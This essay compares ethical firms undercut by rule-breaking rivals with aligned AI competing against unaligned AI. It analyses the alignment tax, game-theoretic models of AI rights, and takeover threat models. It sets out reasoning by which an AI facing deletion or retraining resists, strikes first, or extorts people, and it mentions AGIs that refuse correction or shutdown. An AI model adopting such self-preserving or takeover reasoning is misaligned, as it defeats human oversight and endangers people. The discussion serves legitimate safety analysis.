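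In the model, firms set prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then secretly decides how much to cheat. Cheating earns the firm more per customer, but it troubles the manager's conscience and raises the chance that a regulator will prove the offense and take a share of the firm's profit.

When new competitors arrive, each firm has fewer customers. This reduces the gain from cheating, the guilt and the expected penalty in the same proportion, so by itself it doesn't change how much a firm cheats. The effect of competition depends on the profit from each customer. If competition lowers that profit, a firm has less to lose from a penalty and cheats more, while a higher profit has the opposite effect.

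Profit margins usually fall when competitors enter, but in some niche markets they rise, because firms give up on their less committed customers and charge the loyal ones more. Thanassoulis cites credit cards as a market where margins have stayed high despite hundreds of competing banks.

Thanassoulis also distinguishes two kinds of guilt. A manager may consider some misconduct calmly and feel worse the more harm it does. Other misconduct provokes an instinctive revulsion that is equally strong however many customers it affects. A small firm rarely earns enough from cheating to overcome this revulsion, so in his model, markets with many small firms stay free of such misconduct. He guesses that pressure selling belongs to the first kind and money laundering to the second.

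| Kind of misconduct | Effect of new competitors on margins | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed coolly | Margins fall | Clean | Misconduct |
| Weighed coolly | Margins rise | Misconduct | Clean |
| Provokes revulsion | Margins fall | Clean | Clean |
| Provokes revulsion | Margins rise | Misconduct | Clean |

In markets of intermediate size, misconduct that provokes revulsion can go either way, and the same market could be clean or corrupt.

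The model gives conscience a large role, but it also assumes some enforcement. Suppose there were no penalty, each dollar gained by cheating cost a customer $3, and a manager counted a dollar of harm to a customer as 20 cents of harm to himself. He would feel 60 cents of guilt for every dollar gained, so he would cheat as much as he could, however many competitors he had. Without the penalty, the model matches the irrelevance result for misconduct that managers weigh calmly, and whether a firm cheats depends only on its owner's values.

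Wary customers can help prevent cheating. In the model, no firm cheats if each dollar gained by cheating costs customers $4 and at least half of them anticipate the cheating. These customers distrust low prices because they expect the firm to make up the difference by cheating them. That keeps prices high, which gives firms more to lose from a penalty.

Good conduct can also spread between firms, which is Shleifer's mechanism in reverse. When one of two competitors becomes more ethical, it cheats less and has to charge more. In an ordinary market, its rival can then raise prices too, and cheats less because it has more profit at risk.

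Thanassoulis points out that the penalty need not be a fine from the state. A chief executive may lose her job because customers or investors are angry, and a firm may lose its future profits.

### Honesty for the sake of future business

The prospect of future business can keep a firm honest even if its owner has no conscience at all. Suppose a supplier can cheat a customer once and gain *g*. The customer then leaves for good, and the supplier loses a profit of *v* in every later period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the supplier gives to the next period compared with the present one. It is lower if the supplier is impatient, or if the relationship might end anyway. The total loss from cheating is

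*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*),

and cheating does not pay if this is at least *g*.

With *v* = 10 and *g* = 60, a supplier with *d* = 0.9 would lose 90 by cheating, more than the 60 it would gain, so it stays honest. At *d* = 0.8 it would lose only 40, so it cheats. The supplier stays honest when *d* is above *g*/(*g* + *v*), which is about 0.86 here.

The condition is harder to meet if customers are slow to find out. At *d* = 0.9, if the losses began in the fifth period after the offense instead of the first, they would be worth only about 59, and the supplier would cheat. If customers left at once but later forgave the supplier, they would need to stay away for at least 11 periods to deter cheating. Thanassoulis observes that in the classic models of reputation, customers punish a dishonest firm forever, whereas financial firms commonly pay a fine and keep trading.

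Competition can also reduce *v*. If a supplier earns no more from a customer than it needs to stay in business, losing the customer costs it nothing and *v* is zero. Reputation therefore works best for firms with profit to spare, which are also the firms that Shleifer expected to resist competition. Thanassoulis describes a related argument that banks with little competition take fewer risks that could lose them their charters, because high future profits make those charters worth more. Later studies have disagreed about whether banks behave this way.

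If the one-off gain from cheating is very large, only an extremely patient supplier will stay honest. If *v* stays at 10 and *g* rises to 1,000, the supplier needs a *d* of at least 0.99. If *g* is 100,000, it needs about 0.9999. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AI. A dishonest supplier still needs customers next year, but an unaligned AI that could take control of most of the world's resources might never need anyone's cooperation again. Its *g* would be enormous and its *v* would be close to zero, because people would have nothing left to withhold, so no amount of patience would keep it honest.

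An unaligned AI might also expect its developer to replace it within months. Unless it cared about what happened afterward, it would have a low *d*, and even a modest gain could be worth losing its reputation. Repeated dealing gives more reassurance about weaker systems that depend on people for a long time, and about AI companies, which want to keep their customers.

### Whether alignment is expensive at all

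If alignment adds no cost, competition does not put an aligned AI at a disadvantage. In 2023, some AI researchers argued that people were too quick to assume a large alignment tax. After its first round of training, a language model only continues whatever text it receives, so it is of little use for most work. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. This training greatly narrows the range of text the model produces, but it also makes the model worth paying for. Buyers will often give up some range for reliability. Similarly, nobody will buy a robot or a driverless car if the damage it causes outweighs the value of its work.

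The measurements in Canale's review and in *Alignment Pretraining* support part of this, since the tax was mostly small and sometimes negative for larger models.

But a model that pleases its users is not necessarily aligned. Customers reward a model for following instructions because they can see when it fails, but they can't reward it for lacking a hidden backdoor, which they have no way to check. El and Zou's simulated customers did not penalize false claims in a sales pitch, and a customer gets nothing extra from OpenAI's new monitoring. Some of the tax therefore remains where customers can't see what they are paying for or where the harm would fall on someone else.

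The 2023 argument also held that some abilities are dangerous without being valuable. In one well-known scenario, an AI kills everyone so it can spend billions of years turning the universe into paperclips. No company needs an AI that plans that far ahead, so a developer could limit the AI's planning to a few months and lose almost none of its value.

Critics replied that nobody knew a reliable way to limit how far ahead an AI plans, although others pointed to possible methods, such as training it to care much less about distant rewards. Even an AI limited to three-month plans could still regard people as a threat, for instance because they might build a competing AI in that time. The limit would at least remove its reason to colonize other solar systems.

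Competition could also gradually erode the limit. An AI is more useful if it can plan for a week rather than a day, and more useful still if it can plan for a year. Each extension brings in some revenue, and none is obviously the one that goes too far. This objection is stronger than the first because it applies even if the limit works perfectly. Companies might lose little revenue by staying within the safe range while customers want nothing beyond it, but lose much more once customers do.

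The researchers who doubted the tax also questioned whether a small one would hurt a company in the market. It would in a perfectly efficient market, but a few large and fairly cautious companies dominated AI in 2023, and they seemed able to absorb it. OpenAI appeared to have held GPT-4 back for months before releasing it. The researchers expected competition to settle into a slow and comfortable oligopoly. One critic replied that the nuclear arms race took more than half a century and enormous political changes to settle down. Another pointed out that extra safety steps are a burden even without competition, since each is one more thing a developer has to get right.

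OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 suggests that a leading company has some room to maintain standards despite competition. But a company that can absorb the one-time loss from a pause may still struggle to keep paying for monitoring, especially if its rivals skip the monitoring and spend the money on building better models.

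## The view that unaligned AI would still face law or a stronger majority

The comparison between ethical firms and aligned AI is much weaker if nobody can punish an unaligned AI, but some writers think somebody could. In one version of this view, an unaligned AI would obey the law out of self-interest, because it would need courts and property as much as a company does. In the other, people and their aligned AIs could police it themselves, because they would be stronger.

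### Law instead of shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values* quotes a passage in which he compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't need the locals to share her tastes, but she needs them to respect her property. Hanson thinks that if the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, though no longer at the center of events.

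Hanson's argument depends heavily on humans and machines being under the same law. Machines that trade and invest would want rules against theft, and if one machine could seize a person's savings without penalty, the others would have reason to worry about their own. The machines would therefore respect human property even if they didn't care about people at all.

The AI researcher Katja Grace mostly agreed, but she thought shared values would be far better if people could get them. An economy of agents who wanted most of all to please you would do more for you than one whose agents merely traded with you. Shared values are hard to verify, however. An agent much cleverer than its observers will pursue its goals by steps they don't foresee, so they can't easily infer them from its behavior, though they can more easily see whether it has broken a rule.

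Grace pointed out that people already treat organizations this way. A company that sells cheap red paint may pollute a river that its customers also care about. An inspector would struggle to find out whether the company gave its workers their toilet breaks, and would find it practically impossible to tell whether its policy on breaks best balanced everyone's interests. So the state makes rules and punishes companies that break them, whatever their managers value.

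Grace allowed one exception, for a single AI that quickly became powerful enough to control everything. Nobody else could enforce a rule against it, so only its values would matter. But she expected AI to improve in smaller steps, and thought it would be a long time before any single agent became more powerful than the rest of society.

### Reasons for an unaligned AI to behave

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argues that the law could give most unaligned AIs good reasons to obey it. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it steals, somebody may switch it off before it can make any. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or make paperclips openly and end up with more. These incentives would not deter an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, but Barnett thinks few possible goals are like that.

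Barnett gives a similar account of human honesty. He says people rarely plan elaborate frauds because frauds usually fail, but cheating spreads when it works, as with students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. He expects schools to respond by changing the rules, perhaps by making students work under supervision. This is close to Shleifer's account of how bad practices spread, and it means Barnett's optimism depends on enforcers keeping up with cheats.

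A critic replied that property would make an AI richer without making crime unprofitable. Owning property lets an AI make more paperclips, but an AI that owns property and also secretly starts a pandemic may make even more, since AIs don't get sick. Suppose the pandemic would double the AI's wealth, but the AI would lose everything if caught. Even with a 40% chance of being caught, it would end up on average with 1.2 times its original wealth.

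Barnett answered that a pandemic would be a bad plan in the near future, because it would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. Later, when people controlled much less of the world, Barnett argued, AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to, just as hardly anyone today has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers. This argument addresses violence meant to remove a rival. It applies less well to violence meant to take what others own, since hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who wanted to use it.

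### Why people and AIs might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the argument in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, using game theory to ask which legal rights would give an unaligned AI a reason to keep the peace. They consider AIs that can anticipate what people will do and that might win a fight but aren't certain to.

Today an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law allows the developer to delete or retrain the old one. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the developer's side. Each side also has a reason to make its first attack decisive, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back.

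Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these values:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace is worth 6,000 in total, more than any other outcome. But if people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So it does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true of people. Both therefore attack and get 2,000 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on how the payoffs rank, and this ranking assumes that it is better to strike first than to defend.

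A right not to be deleted might seem to solve the problem. Suppose developers had to keep their old AIs running but could still take nearly everything those AIs produced. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI would then get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 from a war, and people would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

This peace is fragile, though. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. Everything the AI gains also comes out of people's share, so it has reason to suspect that people will take the right back.

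### How trade could keep the peace

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein value an honest exchange at 3 for each side, no exchange at 1, and a swindle at 5 for the swindler. If a court can make the swindler pay compensation, swindling is worth only 2, and both sides prefer to be honest.

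A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. A court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one for a vaccine. To benefit from it, an AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Corporations already have all these rights, and their goals also differ from those of the people they deal with.

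In each round, the two sides can now trade for 3 each or attack. An attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, but it ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, each does better by leaving the other alive.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but for an impatient enough AI no number of rounds would do. With *d* as the weight on the next round, as before, trading forever is worth

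3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If a round is a day, this is a modest requirement, because an AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer trade. If a round is a year, it is a severe one. An AI that saw a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything would value trade at only about 3,000, so it would attack.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if the war erased everything it had earned from trade. If it could keep its earnings, it would do best to trade until the last round and then attack. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked what would happen if both sides expected AIs to become overwhelmingly strong, and Salib agreed that this would be a problem. If both sides can foresee a date when trade will stop being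 worthwhile, they will expect a war then, and each has a reason to start it now. His scheme therefore works only if both sides think trade could continue indefinitely.

Even then, peace requires trust. If the AI expects people to attack, it should attack too, because it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If trade would be worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, the AI should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. If trade would be worth 20,000, it should trade unless it is about 94% sure that people will attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could safely have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

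Much of that cost would fall on AI companies. Filan doubted that a company could make money from an AI that was free to stop working for it. Salib accepted that companies might respond to such a law by moving abroad or by not building AIs of this kind. He suggested that an AI could owe its developer a share of its revenue, up to a limit. A company that granted these rights voluntarily would be an ethical firm with a very expensive standard, and its rivals would still own their AIs outright.

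Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade can restrain people with conflicting goals. But a very capable AI might be able to cheaply replace everything humans offer, which neither side in these cases could do to the other.

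### When people have nothing left to sell

People could sell land and minerals to AIs, but only once. Salib and Goldstein say that for trade to protect people in the long run, AIs must keep buying human labor, which could happen even if AIs were better at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, giving up $500 in fees. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its own time for something more valuable to it.

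The lawyer's time is scarce, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy. An AI that was short of chips could save them by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that was short of energy would lose by keeping human workers alive if it could do their jobs with less energy than they use. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

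Wages could also fall below what people need to live on, or an AI might find explaining a job more trouble than doing it. Filan raised both possibilities, and Salib agreed that either could happen. Carlsmith is more pessimistic, and expects human labor to be wildly uncompetitive in the long run unless somebody imposes massive limits on competition. He thinks human values might still compete if AIs worked on people's behalf, much as parents can protect their children by hiring a guard. But those AIs would be aligned, so if he is right about human labor, people would need aligned AI to have anything to offer an unaligned one.

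Salib and Goldstein disagree with Hanson here. The retirees Hanson describes have no skills to sell, but the law still protects them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI keeps the peace because it expects to gain from future trade, so people who had sold their land and could no longer find work would be in danger.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a very powerful AI, because it would not need trade or fear a war. They also accept that rights could help an AI become that powerful. Peace might give it time to grow rich and strong, so that people avoided an early war they could have won and later faced one they could not win. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional. For example, an AI would have to accept human oversight of any improvements to itself and could not buy weapons. Those conditions would help only if people could still penalize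 the AI for breaking them.

### Whether AIs would leave people outside the law

AIs might need law among themselves and still exclude people from it. Human societies have often done this to one another. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Other people in Portugal could still own property and make contracts. But a lender could not recover money from a merchant in the Inquisition's prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

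The case partly supports Hanson, because taking one group's property frightened others and damaged the country's trade. But these effects did not protect the victims. The king and the nobles could do little to stop the Church, and the Inquisition used the money it seized to look for more people to accuse.

A Portuguese merchant might fear that somebody would accuse him next. But if AIs agreed to take property only from people, each AI could be fairly sure that its own was safe, because no AI would be mistaken for a human being. Barnett's critic similarly argued that all AIs could gain by agreeing to take what people own, and that very competent AIs would probably manage to agree.

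Barnett replies that today's AIs will one day be weak compared with newer ones, so they have a selfish reason to support a rule that protects the less capable. He compares this to the way people protect the elderly, partly because they expect to be old themselves. He adds that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and that they may find ways to enhance their own abilities. The comparison with old age is his strongest point, because it gives AIs a reason to protect people that does not depend on what people can produce. But a rule that protected every AI, however outdated, would serve the same purpose without covering people.

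Salib and Goldstein's game cannot settle this because it treats all AIs as a single player. They defend that choice by saying the first such AI might exist as millions of copies with identical goals, which could act as one. But copies that never disagreed would have little need for law among themselves, so people would have no legal system to share with them. Hanson's argument only works if there are many AIs with conflicting interests. Whether he or his critics are right then depends on whether those AIs would trust one another more if the law covered everybody.

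Even if AIs preferred bargaining to war, the bargain could be bad for people. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would then expect 40% from a war, so both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning were instead 95%, they would expect 76% from a war and people would expect 4%. People would then have reason to accept a settlement that gave them 5%.

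Barnett's critic called such settlements extortion. He argued that as AIs became stronger, their offers would get worse, until they offered people a painless death in exchange for not resisting, and that even this would be better for both sides than a war.

### AIs built to obey the law

Developers could also try to build AIs that obey the law even when crime would pay. Noam Kolt and his co-authors set out this approach in 2026 and called it legal alignment. Salib and Goldstein contrast a similar proposal, training AIs to want to comply with the law, with their own, which is meant for AIs that lack this motivation and need another reason to behave.

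An AI with legal alignment would refuse to commit a profitable crime even if nobody could catch it, and it would refuse to help a user commit one. This would make that AI safer, but it would not restrain an AI whose training had gone wrong or whose developer had not tried to align it with the law. A law-abiding AI competing with one of these would be in the same position as an ethical firm whose rival breaks the law and goes unpunished.

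### The majority as enforcer

The other version of this view relies on a majority strong enough to stop an unaligned AI, whether or not the AI wants anything from people or from the law. In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, the majority is large enough to do this, as Christiano notes, so people don't have to copy the AI. This would also help people whose scruples prevented them from copying it.

Whether they could stop it depends partly on how much harder it is to defend than to attack. Suppose people hold a share *s* of all resources, the AI holds the rest, and people must spend *m* dollars to block an attack that costs the AI one dollar. They can afford to block everything the AI can throw at them if

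*m* ≤ *s*/(1 − *s*).

If people hold 99% of resources, they can cope even if defense takes 99 times as many resources as attack, but with 60% they can cope only if it takes no more than 1.5 times as many. Some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. For example, releasing a dangerous virus could take few resources, while protecting everyone from it could take an enormous amount.

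People would also have to agree to act, and each country or company would be tempted to let others pay, since it would benefit if they stopped the AI. If people put only a tenth of their resources into defense, the ratio of defense to attack spending they could sustain would fall from 99 to 9.9. Their lead would also have to last. In the earlier example with a growth gap of one percentage point, people still held 91% of all resources after 230 periods, but by then they could have afforded only about a tenth as much defense for each dollar the AI spent on attack. A majority that wants to stop an unaligned AI should therefore act early.

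People can act early only if they know that the AI is a threat, but they may get a warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to delete it may attempt a takeover that will probably fail, because a small chance is better than none. An AI may also overestimate its strength, or try for something less ambitious than taking over the world. The first serious attempts may therefore come from AIs that people can still defeat.

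This fits awkwardly with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would make early attacks less likely by giving AIs a reason not to gamble. If an AI then waited until it was strong, people might never see the failed attempt that would have warned them.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that people could organize a good enough defense. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human work.) He argues that it might take extreme measures, such as stopping anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary, or relying on friendly AGIs that would fight the dangerous ones and refuse to be corrected or switched off. A third possibility is a vast defense system that governments would build after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe.

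Byrnes thinks the world is unlikely to do any of this, even where it is technically possible. It is hard to build an AGI that is both safe and strong enough to help, and mistakes in using it could be disastrous. Responsible people would also be reluctant to use their AGIs aggressively. For example, a careful company would not break into a stranger's data center to shut down a dangerous AI, because that would be a crime. A law-abiding majority would need a government to authorize the break-in, so this version of the view may still depend on the state.

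Salib and Goldstein ask less of the defenders, who need only make an attack a worse choice for an AI than peaceful trade. Suppose people had an emergency off switch that worked half the time and left a defeated AI with nothing. An attack on peaceful people would then be worth 2,500 on average instead of 5,000, and trade would be worth more than attacking after 834 rounds instead of 1,667. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. This could harm AIs far more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

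An unreliable defense is useful against an AI that has something to lose. But an AI that expects its developer to delete it tomorrow would still prefer a 50% chance of victory to deletion. People would need a defense that almost never failed to be safe from that AI, and Byrnes's doubts would apply in full.

### How much control would be too much

Carlsmith worries that an enforcer strong enough to stop every ruthless competitor would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. Without limits, competition might gradually destroy much of what people value, such as leisure, beauty and concern for the weak. But the institutions that imposed the limits could be authoritarian and could last forever. They might also prevent useful change, or fail suddenly after people had come to depend on them. Byrnes's friendly AGIs illustrate the danger, because nobody could remove them if they turned out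 to be less friendly than people thought.

How much control people would need depends on how much harm a weak competitor could do. Nobody would have to watch everyone if every settlement could defend itself with a reasonable amount of resources, but if one small group could destroy everything, somebody would have to police every place where such a group might form. The reader of Carlsmith's talk who thought defenders would probably have the advantage in space also gave the extreme example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outward and destroy whatever it reached. If someone could trigger it deliberately, even an enforcer that controlled 99% of the universe would not be safe from the other 1%.

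The same reader estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Suppose a system of control would stop every locust but might become a permanent tyranny in which the future lost all its value. By that estimate, ignoring the locusts would be better if the chance of tyranny was more than about 20%.

The reader still wanted precautions while nobody knew whether defense was easier. People would therefore have to set up some of the controls before knowing whether they needed them. If they later learned that defense was easy, they could safely relax the controls, provided the enforcer let them.

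## What happens to compliant firms when rivals go unpunished

A garage that starts passing dirty cars in emissions tests to please its customers may stay open for decades, but it has abandoned its standard. A careful firm can also close while its standard survives, because other careful firms take over its customers. If an AI company stays in business by giving up on alignment, its survival is not evidence that aligned AI can compete.

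If the policing view is right, firms whose rivals can safely skip a costly standard should either drop it too or go out of business. Six cases come close to testing this, but rivals face some punishment in all of them, and only one is a randomized experiment.

### Legal and illegal cannabis in California

California began licensing non-medical cannabis sales in January 2018. Licensed businesses must pay taxes and fees and have their products tested. Unlicensed businesses do neither, and they compete for many of the same customers. ERA Economics' *California Cannabis Market Outlook* (2025), which the state's cannabis regulator commissioned, estimates the size of both markets. ERA estimated licensed output from tax and tracking records, consumption from a federal drug survey, and illegal output from the number of plants that government agencies destroy.

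| Year | Licensed output (million pounds) | Total consumption (million pounds) | Licensed share | Licensed wholesale price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.84 | 2.51 | 33% | $1,377 |
| 2021 | 0.98 | 2.66 | 37% | $1,297 |
| 2022 | 1.11 | 3.04 | 37% | $791 |
| 2023 | 1.28 | 3.41 | 38% | $750 |
| 2024 | 1.43 | 3.80 | 38% | $721 |

Licensed output grew by 11.8% in 2024, but consumption grew by about 11%, so the licensed share barely changed. ERA had survey results only up to 2022 and projected consumption for 2023 and 2024. It estimates that the licensed share in 2024 was between 29% and 54%.

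As a group, then, licensed businesses have held on to more than a third of the market, but many individual growers did worse. The number of businesses with a cultivation license fell by 15% between 2022 and late 2024. The number of licenses fell by 42%, but that exaggerates the closures, because one business can hold several licenses and some growers merged small licenses into larger ones. MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* (2025) cites a separate analysis that found more inactive or surrendered licenses than active ones.

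Outdoor growers suffered most. Adjusted for inflation, their prices fell by 74% between late 2020 and late 2024, and the number of small outdoor licenses dropped by 60% in two years, partly through mergers. Indoor cannabis sells for 4.7 times as much as outdoor cannabis, and its price fell by 46%. The number of indoor licenses fell only from 926 to 874 in the year to October 2024. This roughly fits Shleifer's argument about profits if indoor growers have more profit to spare, although indoor cannabis also costs more to grow.

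Some of these growers would probably have closed without any illegal competition. Licensed growers were using only 36% of the growing area their licenses allowed, which suggests that too many had entered the market. Colorado and Oregon had even larger price crashes a few years after legalization. ERA concludes that the data are too poor to measure how far illegal sellers push down licensed prices. But it finds that licensed prices in California, Colorado, Oregon and Washington move together, even though nobody can legally ship cannabis between those states. ERA attributes this to the illegal market connecting them.

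#### Taxes, bans and weak enforcement

High taxes are one reason licensed businesses struggle. State excise taxes and license fees come to about 77.5% of the wholesale value of licensed cannabis, compared with 29.5% for tobacco and 8.4% for alcohol. In July 2022 California stopped collecting a tax of $161 per pound of flower from growers. Wholesale prices may have fallen by more than that, so most of the benefit seems to have gone to distributors, shops and consumers. The licensed share stayed at 37% to 38%.

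A tax increase in July 2025, which the state has since repealed, also had little visible effect on the amount sold. Licensed sales fell from $4.2 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2025, according to MJBizDaily's *California cannabis sales dip below $4 billion amid tax turmoil* (2026), but unit sales fell by less than 1%. Neither change shows that taxes are harmless, because the first removed only one of several taxes and the second did not last long.

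Local bans are a separate problem, because a licensed shop can't compete in a town that forbids it to open. In July 2024, 57% of California's cities and counties allowed no cannabis shops, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Condition and Health of the Cannabis Industry in California* (2025). By February 2026 the figure had fallen only to 56%. The southern San Joaquin Valley accounts for 5.6% of the state's cannabis consumption but only 2.9% of its licensed sales. In Fresno County, part of that region, licensed sales nearly doubled from $40 million in 2022 to $78 million in 2023. But most regions have about the same share of sales as of consumption, so the bans can't explain everything.

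ERA estimates that government agencies destroy between 7.5% and 18.3% of the illegal cannabis plants grown in California. If losing the plants were the only punishment, an illegal grower's expected penalty would be at most 18.3% of the crop's value. The full penalty, including fines and the risk of prison, would have to be four to ten times the value of the lost plants for the expected penalty to match the 77.5% in state taxes and fees on licensed cannabis. The comparison is rough because consumers pay part of the tax, but it suggests that breaking the law costs much less than following it.

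The state could enforce the law more strictly, but the regulator pays for enforcement out of license fees, so licensed businesses fund the policing of their rivals and their own costs rise further. According to Newsroom America, California authorities seized or destroyed more than 139,000 pounds of illegal cannabis in 2026 through late October, about 2% of ERA's lowest estimate of annual illegal output.

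Stricter enforcement in New York City may have helped legal cannabis shops. *Mayor Adams Celebrates Shut Down of More Than 750 Illegal Cannabis Shops* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2024) reports that officers closed 779 illegal shops in about three months and issued more than $65 million in penalties. One state legislator said the closures covered almost half of the city's illegal shops. CBS News quoted the state's governor as saying that sales at legal shops near the closed ones had risen by 27%, and News 12 later reported an average rise of 72% at legal shops. Both figures came from officials who wanted the campaign to look successful. New York's legal market was also young and growing quickly, and the state changed its cannabis tax at about the same time. The 27% figure is more useful because it covers the shops that had most to gain from the closures, but we would need to compare them with legal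 shops elsewhere to know how much of the increase came from enforcement.

### Registered firms in poorer countries

*Learning in the Shadows* (Guo and Lagos Mondragon, 2025) cites estimates that 60% to 70% of firms in developing countries are informal. These firms do not register with the government, and they avoid taxes and labor rules that apply to registered firms. Registered firms have still survived in these countries, so unpunished rivals do not always drive out compliant firms.

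La Porta and Shleifer (2014), in *Informality and Development*, explain why informal firms have not driven out registered ones. Informal firms are typically small and inefficient, with poorly educated owners, and they produce too little for avoiding taxes to make up the difference. They also have little contact with the formal economy. Most continue for years or decades without growing much or registering, and registered firms gradually take over as a country gets richer.

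In Brazil, registered businesses produce about 2.3 times as much value as informal ones of the same size in the same industry. If an informal firm produces $100 of value, a similar registered firm produces $230. Taxes and regulations would have to take more than $130 of that, or about 57%, before the informal firm was left with more. This overstates the registered firm's advantage because it leaves out the cost of capital, and the registered firm has about five times as much capital.

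Part of this advantage may come from the state. A registered firm can advertise openly, borrow from a bank and sue a customer who doesn't pay, while an informal firm may have to stay small to avoid attention. If so, the state helps compliant firms even when it rarely punishes their rivals. But if lack of registration were the main thing holding informal firms back, making registration cheaper should help them. La Porta and Shleifer report that cheaper registration persuades few informal firms to register and does not lead to economic growth.

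Other research on Brazil is less reassuring. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea 2018) estimates why informal firms stay informal, using a model in which firms differ in productivity and choose whether to register. Just under half are too unproductive to survive if they follow the rules, as La Porta and Shleifer would expect. About 9% could do well as registered firms but can't afford to register. The remaining 42% or so could survive as registered firms but earn more by evading the rules. These are the unconstrained rivals at issue in the policing view.

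*Wages and Informality in Developing Countries*, which also fits a model to Brazilian data, finds equally productive firms in the formal and informal sectors. In that model, stricter enforcement raises wages and total output without raising unemployment, because workers move to more productive jobs. Guo and Lagos Mondragon add that many high-income Brazilian entrepreneurs run informal businesses and are more likely than others to register later, so evasion may be a way for them to get started.

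A registered firm can also break the rules. Ulyssea distinguishes firms that never register from registered firms that hire some workers without declaring them. A government that counted only registrations would treat the second kind of firm as compliant, even though it had dropped part of the standard to compete. A crackdown on one kind of evasion may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

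These studies are the best evidence that compliant firms can win without much policing, but that result depends on the evaders being worse at business. The registered firms La Porta and Shleifer studied survive because they are more productive, for reasons that have little to do with obeying the law. The alignment tax puts aligned AI in the opposite position, closer to that of a registered firm competing with one of the productive evaders Ulyssea describes. The Brazilian estimates also come from models of a single economy, and we can't tell from them how many registered firms closed because of informal competition.

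### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State relies on private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state sets the price of the test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They make much more from repairs, which can cost the owner of an ordinary car over $2,000 a year. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages therefore have a good reason to break the law by passing cars that should fail.

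Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Among cars of the same make, model, age and mileage, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each additional competitor, garages passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times as much effect as the average one, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had about six competitors.

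The researchers did not catch any garage cheating, so they had to rule out innocent explanations, such as the possibility that mechanics in crowded areas learn more from one another. But garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more of them when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on whether luxury cars passed, and their owners rarely switch garages.

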